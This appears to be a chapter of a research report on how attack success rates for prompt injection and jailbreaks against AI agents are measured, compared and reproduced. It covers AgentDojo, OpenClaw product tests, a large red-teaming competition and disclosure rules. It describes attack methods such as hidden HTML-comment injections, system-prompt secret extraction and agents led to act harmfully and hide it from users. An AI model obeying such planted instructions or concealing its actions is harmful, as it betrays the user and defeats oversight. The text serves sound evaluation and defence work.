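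*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports tests of five attacker goals that ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%. Running a malicious program was among the goals that often succeeded, while the file theft rarely succeeded but would do great damage. An average gives a harmless email and a ransom demand equal weight, so the rate for each goal is worth reporting separately.

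How researchers select test cases also shapes the distribution. Li, Hu and colleagues kept a generated case only if the attack had already worked against OpenClaw running DeepSeek V4 Pro. After 1,500 generation attempts, about 20% of the injection cases and 46% of the trigger cases had passed all the checks, including this one. When the researchers ran the finished benchmark on the same product and model, the attacks succeeded in 81.3% of injection cases and 90.7% of trigger cases. The rates were below 100% even though every attack had presumably worked before, probably because the agent's behaviour varies from run to run.

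This selection makes sense for a benchmark that is meant to be hard, and the researchers present the high rates as a sign of its quality. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in to at most 1% of the attacks in AgentDojo but to more than 60% of the injection cases in the new benchmark when they ran in OpenClaw. Both results may be accurate. The first concerns older attacks on an older kind of agent, and the second concerns attacks that the researchers had selected because they worked on a similar target. Neither describes the attacks that an ordinary customer is likely to face.

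### One set of runs, several rates

The conditions include how researchers combine many tries into one figure. Imagine a test of the email assistant with three wordings of an attack, each run once on the same ten scenarios. The first wording works in scenarios 1, 2 and 3, the second in 3, 4 and 5, and the third only in scenario 6. That makes seven successes in 30 runs, and a researcher could report any of these figures:

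| What the researcher reports | Rate |
|---|---|
| Share of runs that succeeded | 7 of 30, or 23% |
| Success rate of the best single wording | 3 of 10, or 30% |
| Share of scenarios in which any wording succeeded | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| Share of products with at least one success | 1 of 1, or 100% |

All four figures are correct, and papers have called each of them an attack success rate. The fourth is calculated by the same rule as the 86.1% that Liu and colleagues reported for HouYi. More precise labels can also be ambiguous. Chouldechova and colleagues found that "Top-1" refers to the third kind of figure in one jailbreak study and the second kind in another.

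If a researcher picks the best single wording after seeing the results, its success rate will be partly due to luck. Testing that wording again on new scenarios avoids this problem. CAISI staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute did this when they developed new attacks on an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote the attacks using a random subset of the user tasks and measured them on the remaining tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. Luck in the selection can't explain much of this gap, because the tasks used for measurement played no part in writing the attacks.

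Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of a mismatch is a published comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2 13B Chat. One method, GCG, searches for a string of characters to add to a request. The study ran 500 search steps for each request and took a single answer with the final string. The other method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings. The study tried 49 settings and took eight answers at each, for 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and the judge assessed that one.

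The study reported 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG and concluded that the first was more effective. But 89% is roughly the share of requests for which at least one of 392 answers succeeded, while 31% is the share for which the only answer generated succeeded. A request that gets a harmful answer once in a hundred tries would almost always count as a success under the first rule and a failure under the second. In the medical trial described earlier, this would be like comparing two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one.

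A fairer test would also have given GCG 392 tries, using 392 of the strings from its 500 steps. Generation Exploitation might still have had the higher success rate, but readers can't tell from the published figures. They can rarely correct such a comparison themselves, because few studies keep a record of every answer.

### Repeated attempts

With k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k, as explained earlier, or 65% for p = 0.1 and k = 10. It would be a mistake, though, to take a measured average of 10% and conclude that ten attempts will break 65% of scenarios. The result depends on how the 10% is spread:

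| How the 10% average comes about | Scenarios broken in one attempt | Scenarios broken in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Every scenario has a 10% chance | 10% | 65% |
| Half have a 20% chance, the rest none | 10% | 45% |
| A tenth always succeed, the rest never | 10% | 10% |

A product may be slightly unreliable in every situation, so that repeating an attack improves the attacker's chances, or it may have a fixed weakness in certain situations, so that repetition gains nothing. One attempt per scenario cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers have to repeat each scenario several times and report the results by scenario.

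In its January 2025 work, CAISI repeated the attacks for its five goals 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each attempt, practically all of them would have worked at least once, since the chance of 25 failures in a row is less than one in a billion. The remaining 20% shows that the agent resisted some attacks far more reliably than others. Those attacks might still work with more attempts, because an attack with a 10% chance would fail 25 times in a row about 7% of the time.

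The formula also assumes that the attacker repeats the same attack. Real attackers can revise their text after each failure, as HouYi did. *BrowseSafe++* measured how much revision helps by running the original injections once and then allowing up to 64 attempts, each able to build on the agent's earlier responses. The third column below shows what plain repetition would give if every task had the same chance of success.

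| Agent's model | Original injection | Formula for 64 attempts | Measured with revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.7% |

On the original injections, GPT-5.5 looked about four times as resistant as Claude Sonnet 5, but after revision it was about half as resistant. For a given average success rate, plain repetition works best when every task has the same chance of success, so repeating the original attacks could have achieved at most 27% against GPT-5.5. The revised attacks must therefore have been better than the originals. The 0.49% rate is based on only five tasks out of 1,024, but even a true rate of 1.1%, near the top of its margin of error, would raise that maximum to only about 50%.

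For Claude Sonnet 5 the formula gives far too high a figure. Either a few tasks were easy and most were nearly impossible, or the revised attacks were often worse than the originals. The rates for the other five agents in the study rose from 4% or less to between 79% and 95%. So a single-attempt rate is a poor guide to what a patient attacker could achieve, or even to which products would be most vulnerable to one.

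Whether a test should allow one attempt or many depends on the attack. A stranger who can send the email assistant a new message every day without anyone noticing has many attempts at the same victim, but he may have only one if the first odd summary alerts the user. If an attacker sends a single message to thousands of people, the average single-attempt rate determines the number of victims. With enough attempts, whether any succeeded is no longer informative. In CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. By that measure the models were all alike, although the number of successful attacks differed sharply between them.

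### How uncertain a small count is

Ten successes in ten trials don't show that an attack always works. If the true rate were 69%, ten out of ten would still happen about one time in 40. The exact 95% confidence interval for ten out of ten therefore runs from 69% to 100%, and the interval for zero out of ten runs from 0% to 31%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.

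In the tests of Anthropic's Computer Use, the attack worked in ten of ten attempts with the Reddit post and in none of ten with the direct link. The gap is too large to be luck, as explained earlier, but each rate on its own is uncertain, because an attack that fails ten times out of ten could still work on nearly a third of attempts over a longer run.

Smaller differences can easily be due to chance. If an attack works ten times out of ten on one product and seven out of ten on another, Fisher's exact test gives a 21% probability that two equally vulnerable products would differ at least this much. These results are therefore weak evidence that the second product is safer.

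For HouYi's 31 vulnerable applications out of 36, Wilson's method gives a confidence interval of about 71% to 94%, and the exact method gives a slightly wider one. This range would describe commercial applications in general only if the 36 were a random sample of them, but Liu and colleagues took them from one online directory and chose ones that were ready to use without a waiting list. Applications that had a waiting list or weren't in the directory might be better or worse protected, and the interval doesn't account for that.

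Intervals also become too narrow when researchers treat related runs as independent. HouYi's success rate of about 95% per run would have a margin of less than 2 percentage points if its 685 runs were independent. But all the misses were on four applications, so runs on the same application tend to have the same result. Treating each application as one observation gives nearly the same average with a margin of about 5 points. The lower bound of 69% for Computer Use applies only to the one post and task used in those ten trials.

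## Why are results on live products hard to reproduce?

A confidence interval assumes repeated trials of the same system, but a live product may change between trials without outsiders knowing. Suppose a researcher publishes the tea attack on the email assistant, reruns it six months later and gets a clean summary. The company may have replaced the model, added a filter or blocked that particular sentence, or the attack may never have worked more than half the time.

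Greshake and colleagues published all their Bing Chat prompts, with screenshots, but warned that they couldn't guarantee exact reproduction. They couldn't control Bing Chat's text-generation settings, and the web content it searched kept changing.

### What changes between two runs

Companies often update hosted models without announcing it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, that these updates make it nearly impossible to reproduce results or compare attacks fairly. Rando and one co-author work at Anthropic, so they also know the problem from the company's side. The paper doesn't measure how often companies make such changes.

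The hidden processing around the model can also change. When Bing Chat wrote something that clearly broke its rules, the product sometimes deleted the answer halfway through, but the model still answered later questions in the role the attacker had given it. A researcher who saved only the final screen could have recorded this as a failed attack. If Microsoft had adjusted the filter that deleted these answers, the visible result would have changed even with the same model.

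Random variation makes such changes hard to detect. If an attack works 30% of the time, three tries will all fail about a third of the time. If the first team got ten successes in ten trials and the second gets eight, chance easily explains the gap. If the second team gets only five, Fisher's exact test gives about a 3% probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance, so something probably did change. The test can't show whether the model, a filter or the page changed.

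Results on products that search the web also depend on what is online that day. In one test, Greshake and colleagues planted text to stop Bing Chat from using the New York Times as a source. Bing Chat searched for justification and cited an article about Twitter removing the newspaper's "verified" tick, as if this showed a loss of credibility. A year later, the same planted text would probably have led Bing Chat to different articles and a different argument.

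The research itself causes some changes. Researchers normally report an attack to the company before publishing it, so the company may have fixed the flaw by the time anyone else can try to reproduce the result. An outsider who then sees the attack fail can't tell whether the company repaired the underlying weakness or only blocked the published wording. Rando and colleagues point out that developers who train models to resist attacks mainly use known ones. A product tested with old published attacks may therefore look safer than it is. If one product is tested before an attack is published and another afterwards, the comparison favours the second.

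Products can also disappear. Li and colleagues thought MultiOn was extremely vulnerable, but the company reorganised and took the product offline before they began recording success rates. They report that MultiOn "reliably" downloaded and opened an untrustworthy PDF, but nobody can now measure how often it did so.

The loss of MultiOn also changed the phishing test. Li and colleagues considered MultiOn the ideal target because it ran as a browser extension with direct access to the user's email. They used Anthropic's Computer Use instead, which didn't allow them to log in to Gmail beforehand, so they assumed the login details were in the system prompt. The attack succeeded in all ten trials with this setup, but an agent in a browser that is already logged in might behave differently.

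### How much the version matters

Researchers often leave out the information needed to identify what they tested. For *Chasing Shadows* (2025), Evertz, Risse and colleagues reviewed all 72 peer-reviewed papers they could find on language models and security from eight leading security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently, then discussed their disagreements. A larger group settled the 25 of 648 verdicts they still disagreed on.

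They looked for nine pitfalls:

- training data from the internet that nobody checked for poisoning
- labels written by a model that nobody validated
- test data that leaked into training
- training on text that other models had written
- reliance on features unrelated to the task
- inputs too long for the model to read in full
- one fixed prompt for every model
- conclusions about models that the researchers didn't test
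- too little detail to identify the model.

Every paper had at least one of these pitfalls. The most common was the last, which Evertz and colleagues call model ambiguity. It affected 53 papers (73.6%) throughout and parts of nine more, but none of the papers discussed it. Across all nine pitfalls, the papers acknowledged about 16% of the cases.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The reviewers' initial agreement was moderate, averaging 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Evertz and colleagues didn't say which papers had which pitfalls, to avoid harming anyone's reputation, so outsiders can't check individual verdicts. Some totals are also inconsistent, with data leakage affecting 65% of papers in one passage and 57% in another. About half the papers used language models as tools, for example to find bugs in code, so 73.6% isn't the rate for attack studies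 alone. Still, a great many verdicts would have to be wrong for model ambiguity to be rare.

Evertz and colleagues then tested whether the missing detail matters. They put a secret key in a model's system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential, and counted an attack as successful if the key appeared in the answer. They ran 1,000 attacks, spread evenly over 16 types, against each snapshot (a fixed, dated version of a model). They also varied the wording of the system prompt. The table lists each model's snapshots from oldest to newest.

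| Model name | First snapshot | Second snapshot | Third snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.63% | 16.11% | – |
| GPT-4 | 9.56% | 8.05% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.81% | 2.13% | 2.31% |
| GPT-4o | 1.01% | 0.10% | 0.20% |

The attacks succeeded 16% of the time on the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot and 5% of the time on the older one. With about 1,000 attempts on each, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If a team tested the newer snapshot but reported only "GPT-3.5 Turbo", another team could repeat the test on the older one, get the lower rate, and might conclude that the first team had made a mistake.

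GPT-4's two rates fall between those of the two GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots, so whether GPT-4 was more resistant than GPT-3.5 Turbo depends on which of those snapshots a researcher used.

The other rows are weaker evidence. Evertz and colleagues call the differences between those snapshots smaller but notable, though the gaps for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo are small enough to be chance. All these models are old, and the researchers tested them with a made-up secret, not inside a product. The results are useful evidence about method because they show that snapshots under one model name can have very different rates, but they aren't estimates for anything on sale today.

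The model that judges whether an attack succeeded can change over time, just as the target model can. Evertz and colleagues repeated a study that had used "GPT-4" to detect hate speech, testing three snapshots from the GPT-4 family. One found 82% of the hateful posts and another found 41%, partly because the latter applied a stricter definition of hate. If researchers use a hosted model to score attacks and name only its family, a later team could score the same saved answers and get a different success rate.

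Open models, whose weights anyone can download, avoid silent updates, but copies of the same model can differ. Distributors often publish quantised copies, which store the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Evertz and colleagues ran the same attacks on 4-bit copies of CodeLlama 7B from two distributors. The attacks succeeded 15% of the time on one copy and 58% on the other, so "CodeLlama 7B, 4-bit" is not a precise enough description. Evertz and colleagues also suggest that the most compressed copies tend to be more vulnerable, but one 2-bit copy of Llama 2 had the lowest attack success rate of any version of that model, so there is no simple rule for correcting the figures.

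### Testing a stand-in

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing something they control, such as an open model or a mock application, but they risk drawing unjustified conclusions from the results. Evertz and colleagues use the term "surrogate fallacy" for drawing conclusions about one model from tests on another without checking that the results carry over. They found it in 34 of the 72 papers, and only five of those papers discussed it.

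The same mistake occurs when someone tests a bare model or a mock assistant and draws conclusions about a deployed product. Greshake and colleagues' mock could run on GPT-4, as Bing Chat did, but it lacked Microsoft's search customisation and undisclosed safeguards. An attack that works on the mock might therefore fail on Bing Chat.

Testing a bare model as a stand-in can also underestimate the product's attack success rate, because the bare model lacks the mailbox and tools that an attacker would use. So a researcher can't treat the stand-in's rate as an upper or lower limit without knowing how the two systems differ.

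Mock applications are still worth testing. Greshake and colleagues published the code for theirs and designed them so that others could swap in a different model, which nobody outside Microsoft could do with Bing Chat. But these applications call a model on OpenAI's servers, so an exact rerun is possible only while OpenAI keeps offering that version.

Even when researchers test the real product, the company may not be able to tell from their report which configuration they tested. For *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Developers told them that to fix a flaw, they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location. Claude, for example, comes in several model families, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, a developer interface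 or other companies' products. Most of the reporting systems asked only for the model's name or left the other details to a free-text box.

### Protecting other people

The most realistic test of an indirect injection would put the planted text on a public page and wait for the assistant being tested to find it, but other people's assistants might find it first. Greshake and colleagues avoided this risk by opening files from their own computers, and Li and colleagues avoided it by inventing a product that almost nobody would search for.

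These precautions made the tests less realistic. Greshake and colleagues designed a two-stage attack in which a short hidden comment on a Wikipedia page about Albert Einstein would lead the assistant to search for a keyword and find longer instructions elsewhere. Testing it on Bing Chat would have required a public page that the search engine had indexed, so they ran it only on their mock. They believed that planted pages would also work on the real product, citing reports of users who had put instructions for Bing Chat on their personal websites. Those anecdotes make the attack plausible, but they don't show how often the search engine would have picked the planted page.

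Li and colleagues did get their website indexed on Google, but it was about an invented refrigerator, which has hardly any competing pages. A post about ordinary running shoes would have to outrank shops, reviews and thousands of other posts before an agent saw it. Testing that on the live web would mean advertising a fraudulent site to real shoppers, which seems hard to justify. A private copy of a search engine and its pages would be safer, but it would be another substitute for the live web.

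### Permission to run enough trials

Company rules also limit what outsiders can measure. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, researchers must avoid exploiting a flaw "beyond what is minimally required to reasonably prove" that it exists, and they may not use tools that generate substantial traffic. These limits make sense for ordinary software, where every further exploit may put customers' data at risk.

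For a language-model product, however, the rule allows researchers to show that an attack can work but may prevent them from measuring how often it works. Attacking one's own test account 100 times probably harms nobody, but if the first attempt succeeds, the other 99 aren't needed to prove that the flaw exists. Whether those extra attempts would break the policy depends on how Anthropic interprets it, so a cautious researcher might stop early.

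OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty*, a programme through which outsiders report flaws, covers injections that hijack products such as ChatGPT Agent only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. Researchers therefore have to repeat their attacks, which gives better evidence than a single screenshot. But five successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate from 19% to 81%, so a short test can't settle whether an attack qualifies. The threshold also excludes an attack that works one time in ten, which could still do a lot of damage at scale. A collection of accepted reports would therefore make attacks look more reliable than they are.

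Researchers also worry about losing their accounts. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation* that the terms of service and enforcement companies use against misuse also discourage honest safety testing. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, summarises their review of seven leading developers, none of which offered comprehensive protection for outside research. The brief also states that AI companies often suspend researchers who report flaws.

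A ban can distort a study's results as well as stop the work. If a company's monitoring reacts to repeated or blatant attacks, it will tend to cut off those series of trials and let subtler ones finish, so the completed trials would be an unrepresentative sample of what the researcher planned. Opening a new account may allow testing to continue, but it could break the terms of service again and give the researcher different settings.

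Some developers offer official access, but they choose who gets it. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI selects the outside testers in its network and commissions their work, which for some may amount to only five to ten hours a year. That may be enough time to find a flaw, but not to follow a product through several updates.

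### Safe harbours and shared reports

The main proposal for widening access is a safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test in good faith and follow agreed rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* describes a version in which companies would protect such research even when it exposes them to criticism. Researchers would have to protect privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the business.

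In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek criminal charges for good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. But Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer of the bug bounty company HackerOne, told CyberScoop that this policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. A study of a chatbot's harmful answers, for example, may not count as security research.

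In January 2026 HackerOne launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor for its customers. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it and grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. They also agree to support researchers if someone else brings a claim over that testing. Adoption is voluntary, and HackerOne's announcement names no company that had adopted the framework.

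The framework also covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, which is a serious gap for indirect injection. The attack on Computer Use involved Anthropic's agent, Google's search engine and Reddit. If Anthropic adopted the framework, it could authorise the attack on its agent but couldn't permit anyone to plant posts on Reddit.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out conditions for similar legal protection. Researchers would have to disclose flaws responsibly and not misuse sensitive information, and if their conduct were disputed, they would have to show that they had met these conditions. Even without legislation, companies could publish explicit permission to test, a reporting channel and a promise not to retaliate. A product could still change during a test, but researchers with clear permission could run the attacks and the controls close together, before the next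 update, instead of spreading a few trials over several months to avoid attention.

A researcher who finds a flaw that affects several products usually has to report it to each company separately, on forms that ask for different things. The forms in the FLARE-AI survey had between seven and 53 fields. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built a single form that can send one standardised report to several developers and incident databases. Simultaneous reports could also make later comparisons fairer, because a company that hears about an attack before its competitors has more time to block it.

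### What a researcher can save

Evertz and colleagues recommend recording the exact model version, the access method, the date, the prompt format, the generation settings and any processing of the output. A hosted product may show only some of this. Researchers can always record the date and time of each run, which may later let someone match a result to an update the company announced.

| Part of the test | What an outsider can save | What usually stays with the company |
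|---|---|---|
| Product | Product name, subscription, visible version, account settings, country, time of each run | Model weights, system prompt, filters active at the time |
| Input | User's request, planted text, earlier conversation, copies of the pages involved | Search index and ranking, text that the software removed before the model saw it |
| Output | Every answer, including failures; visible actions; screen recordings | Hidden reasoning, internal tool logs, record of which safeguard acted |
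| Scoring | Success criterion, judge's instructions, human labels | The judge itself, if it is a hosted model that the company later withdraws |

The version of a web page that a person sees in a browser may differ from the text that reaches the model. Greshake and colleagues planted their instructions in HTML comments, which a screenshot would not show. Researchers should save the page's source as well as a screenshot, along with the search results that led to the page.

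Complete logs make part of a study repeatable even after the product is gone. Other people can score the saved answers with a different judge, recount the failures or check whether the published transcript was typical. If Li and colleagues had been able to log 20 early runs on MultiOn, readers could still calculate a rate from them. But nobody can use logs to try a new wording, add a missing control or find out how the old product would have answered a different user.

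Only the company can preserve the product, by keeping the model, system prompt, tools and filters together as a dated version. It has good reasons not to offer customers an old version with a known flaw, but it could keep one for testers. Many of companies' safety claims also rest on internal evaluations, which Stanford HAI notes they don't release in a form that outsiders can reproduce.

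## Do benchmarks and public competitions supply the missing numbers?

Benchmarks and public competitions show how many attacks failed and how other systems did on the same tasks, which most case studies do not. Researchers usually get these numbers by testing a target they can control and reset instead of the live product, so the resulting rates seldom describe a product as its customers use it.

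### How AgentDojo works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark with four simulated settings. Each setting is a small program with made-up data, such as an inbox and a calendar, which the agent can read and change using tools. A user task is an ordinary request, such as summarising a day's appointments. An attacker goal is something the user doesn't want, such as sending a security code to a stranger. Some of the emails, files and web pages contain slots that the test software fills with the attack text.

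The software pairs every user task in a setting with every attacker goal in that setting:

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Team chat | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*.

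Each run ends with two automatic checks, one for the user's task and one for the attacker's goal. If the email assistant were in AgentDojo, one check would test whether the summary was right and the other whether it recommended the tea. Most checks inspect the data after the run, for example to see whether an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

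The checks produce three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task without doing anything for the attacker. The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

Reporting usefulness and security separately helps to show whether an agent resisted an attack or was unable to carry it out. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues think this is partly because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. AgentDojo also runs each attacker goal as an ordinary user request to check that an agent can achieve it.

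Researchers can easily run comparisons on a target they can reset. Debenedetti and colleagues tested GPT-4o with attack texts that differed only in the names they used for the model and the user. The attack succeeded in 45.8% of pairs with neutral wording, 47.7% with both names right, and about 23% with either name wrong. A researcher who guessed a name wrong in a case study might have concluded that the product was fairly resistant.

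The overall rate also combines very different results across tasks. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 92% of the team-chat pairs, where the attacker controlled much of what the tools returned. It never achieved one travel goal, which required the agent to book an expensive hotel and also email the user's personal details. The agent often did one of the two, which counted as a failure.

Because the tasks are fixed, other researchers can run the same ones on many systems, whereas they could not give many live email assistants the same inbox. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes running all four settings on 13 models from six providers, with the same scoring for each.

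### 205 test cases on six OpenClaw products

Some evaluations stay closer to real software. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and five company products built on it. The researchers, from Xidian University and the telecoms company China Unicom, wrote 205 test cases in 13 categories based on the stages of a conventional network intrusion, such as reconnaissance, stealing passwords and sending data out.

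| Product | Company | Successful attacks out of 205 | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| QClaw | Tencent | 113 | 55.1% |
| AutoClaw | Zhipu AI | 102 | 49.8% |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot AI | 84 | 41.0% |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | 61 | 29.8% |
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | Open source | 40 | 19.5% |
| MaxClaw | MiniMax | 33 | 16.1% |

The rates here come from the counts by category. The paper's own summary table gives slightly lower percentages, apparently because it divides by 206.

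Reconnaissance and discovery, which gather information about a system, had the highest success rates overall. QClaw and KimiClaw carried out all 14 reconnaissance cases. The products differed more in other categories. QClaw sent data out in 12 of 15 cases, while KimiClaw, MaxClaw and OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini never did.

The most useful comparison is between KimiClaw and OpenClaw when both run Kimi K2.5. Wang, Gao and colleagues found that 84 attacks succeeded on KimiClaw and 50 on OpenClaw. If the cases are independent, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times. This is good evidence that the software around a model can affect the result, though the two set-ups may have differed in other ways. Changing the model inside OpenClaw had less effect. Attacks succeeded 40 times with GPT-5.4 mini and 50 times with Kimi K2.5, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

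The ranking of the six products is less reliable. They ran on different models, including Claude Sonnet 4 in QClaw and GLM-4.6V in AutoClaw. The commands cannot all have been identical either, because the examples for AutoClaw are mostly Windows commands and the examples for the other products are Linux commands. The researchers report a little over 1,200 interactions, or about one for each case on each product, so a product's result on any single case could be due to chance.

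It is also unclear how many of the successes were attacks. Most of the examples are commands given directly to the agent, not instructions planted in something it reads. Some are ordinary administration, such as listing a computer's network connections. One of AutoClaw's successes consisted of printing four short test messages. The researchers recognise that many such commands have legitimate uses, but they report no runs in which a user made the same requests for a legitimate reason. A product that refused all of these requests would therefore get a perfect score, even though it would be useless to an administrator.

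Publishing counts at least lets readers check the conclusions and find errors that a set of screenshots would not reveal. Wang, Gao and colleagues also grouped the categories by stage of the agent's operation, and concluded that QClaw was well protected only when executing tools, where 17 of 84 attacks succeeded. But their counts for the five categories in that group add up to 47, or 56%. The figure of 17 is correct for MaxClaw, so it may be a copying error. For AutoClaw, the same group leaves out the 29 discovery cases, and including them would raise the rate from 24% to 42%.

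### A competition with 271,588 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the red-teaming competition that CAISI also described. Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, ran the competition over three weeks with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

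The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents with tools such as shopping or home automation, 15 for coding agents and 8 for agents that operate a computer through screenshots. In one, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing message. The attacker tries to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Participants could see how the agent responded, revise their text and try again, then submit an attack for judging when they thought it had worked.

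In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the agent's final answer. Requiring concealment widens the gap between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it well enough in about half of those, for a success rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 took it in roughly 2% and hid it in about a quarter of those, for a rate of 0.5%. Gemini's success rate is 17 times Claude's, but it took the harmful action only about eight times as often.

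All the other models fell between these two. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the GPT-5 models were also among the more resistant. The results look different when counted by scenario. Participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

Over the whole competition, 3.2% of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of the 67,634 attempts that participants submitted for judging. A case study would include the successes and perhaps a note that some attempts failed.

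Participants chose which models to attack, so the rates by model are not a controlled comparison. The organisers reduced this problem by hiding the models' names and making the default choice effectively random. They also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model that could process them. Claude Opus 4.5 was still the most resistant, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. But Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) and Nova 1 Premier (51%) were easier to attack than Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%), which had been the weakest by a wide margin in the competition itself.

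Even the reruns favour some models, because the set includes different numbers of attacks that had already worked on each. Of the 2,679 attacks, 344 came from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 from successes against Claude Opus 4.5. Those 44 attacks worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A benchmark built from attacks on an easy target may therefore be a poor test of a harder one.

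The reruns also show that a single success proves little about repeatability. Any of these attacks could have supplied the transcript for a case study, but many failed when the organisers reran them on the model they had originally beaten. The organisers considered the repeat rate for the Claude and GPT models, at least 50%, high enough to remark on.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Once a benchmark's attack texts are public, developers can train a model or a filter to recognise them. When Debenedetti and colleagues released AgentDojo, they warned that it is very easy to build a safeguard that stops any specific attack, and they designed the benchmark so that researchers could add new attacks.

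Wang, Li and colleagues found in their review that 14 of 37 attack papers used automated search to improve the attack text, but most evaluations of safeguards still relied on hand-written templates. They think these evaluations create a false sense of security.

AgentDojo includes a stronger attack that uses the best of four prewritten texts for each pair. It raised the success rate on GPT-4o by another 10 percentage points. But the attack doesn't revise those texts, and the GPT-4o agent had no added safeguards, so the result doesn't show what happens when an attacker studies a particular safeguard and rewrites the attack.

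The competition provides better evidence on that point. One of its targets was SecAlign-70B, a Meta model trained by a published method to resist prompt injection. The organisers kept at most nine successful attacks per model and scenario for the reruns, and they kept 217 against SecAlign-70B, which must cover at least 25 of the 33 scenarios without screenshots. So people who could see the model's responses and try again defeated this safeguard in most of the scenarios they faced. The participants didn't also run a fixed set of older attacks on the same scenarios, so this isn't a before-and-after measurement.

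Other studies report similar results. Choi and colleagues' forged data sometimes got past safeguards that stopped almost all ordinary injections. CAISI's newly developed attacks succeeded about seven times as often as the strongest existing one, though the agent they targeted had no separate published safeguard. Dziemian and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks easily bypassed safeguards with reported attack success rates of 0%.

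A low attack success rate on a fixed benchmark is therefore weak evidence of security. A high rate is more informative, because it shows that a product or model fails even against attacks its developers could have prepared for. The same caution applies to improvements. In *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), extra instructions in the prompt cut the average success rate on a set of attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%. Only a test with attackers who knew about those instructions would show how much of the gain would last.

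### Simulated tools and simplified tasks

Simulated tasks can make a safeguard look better than it is. The most effective safeguard in AgentDojo had the agent choose the tools it needed before reading any outside content. If the user asked for a summary of emails, the agent could give itself a tool for reading mail and none for sending it. The safeguard cut the attack success rate on GPT-4o to 7.5%.

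The safeguard worked so well partly because many of AgentDojo's user tasks only require reading, while the attacker's goals require sending or changing something. In 17% of the pairs of user task and attack, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough for the attack, so the safeguard couldn't help. It also fails when the tools a task needs can't be determined in advance. If a user says "do what the client asks in her email," the tools needed depend on what the email says.

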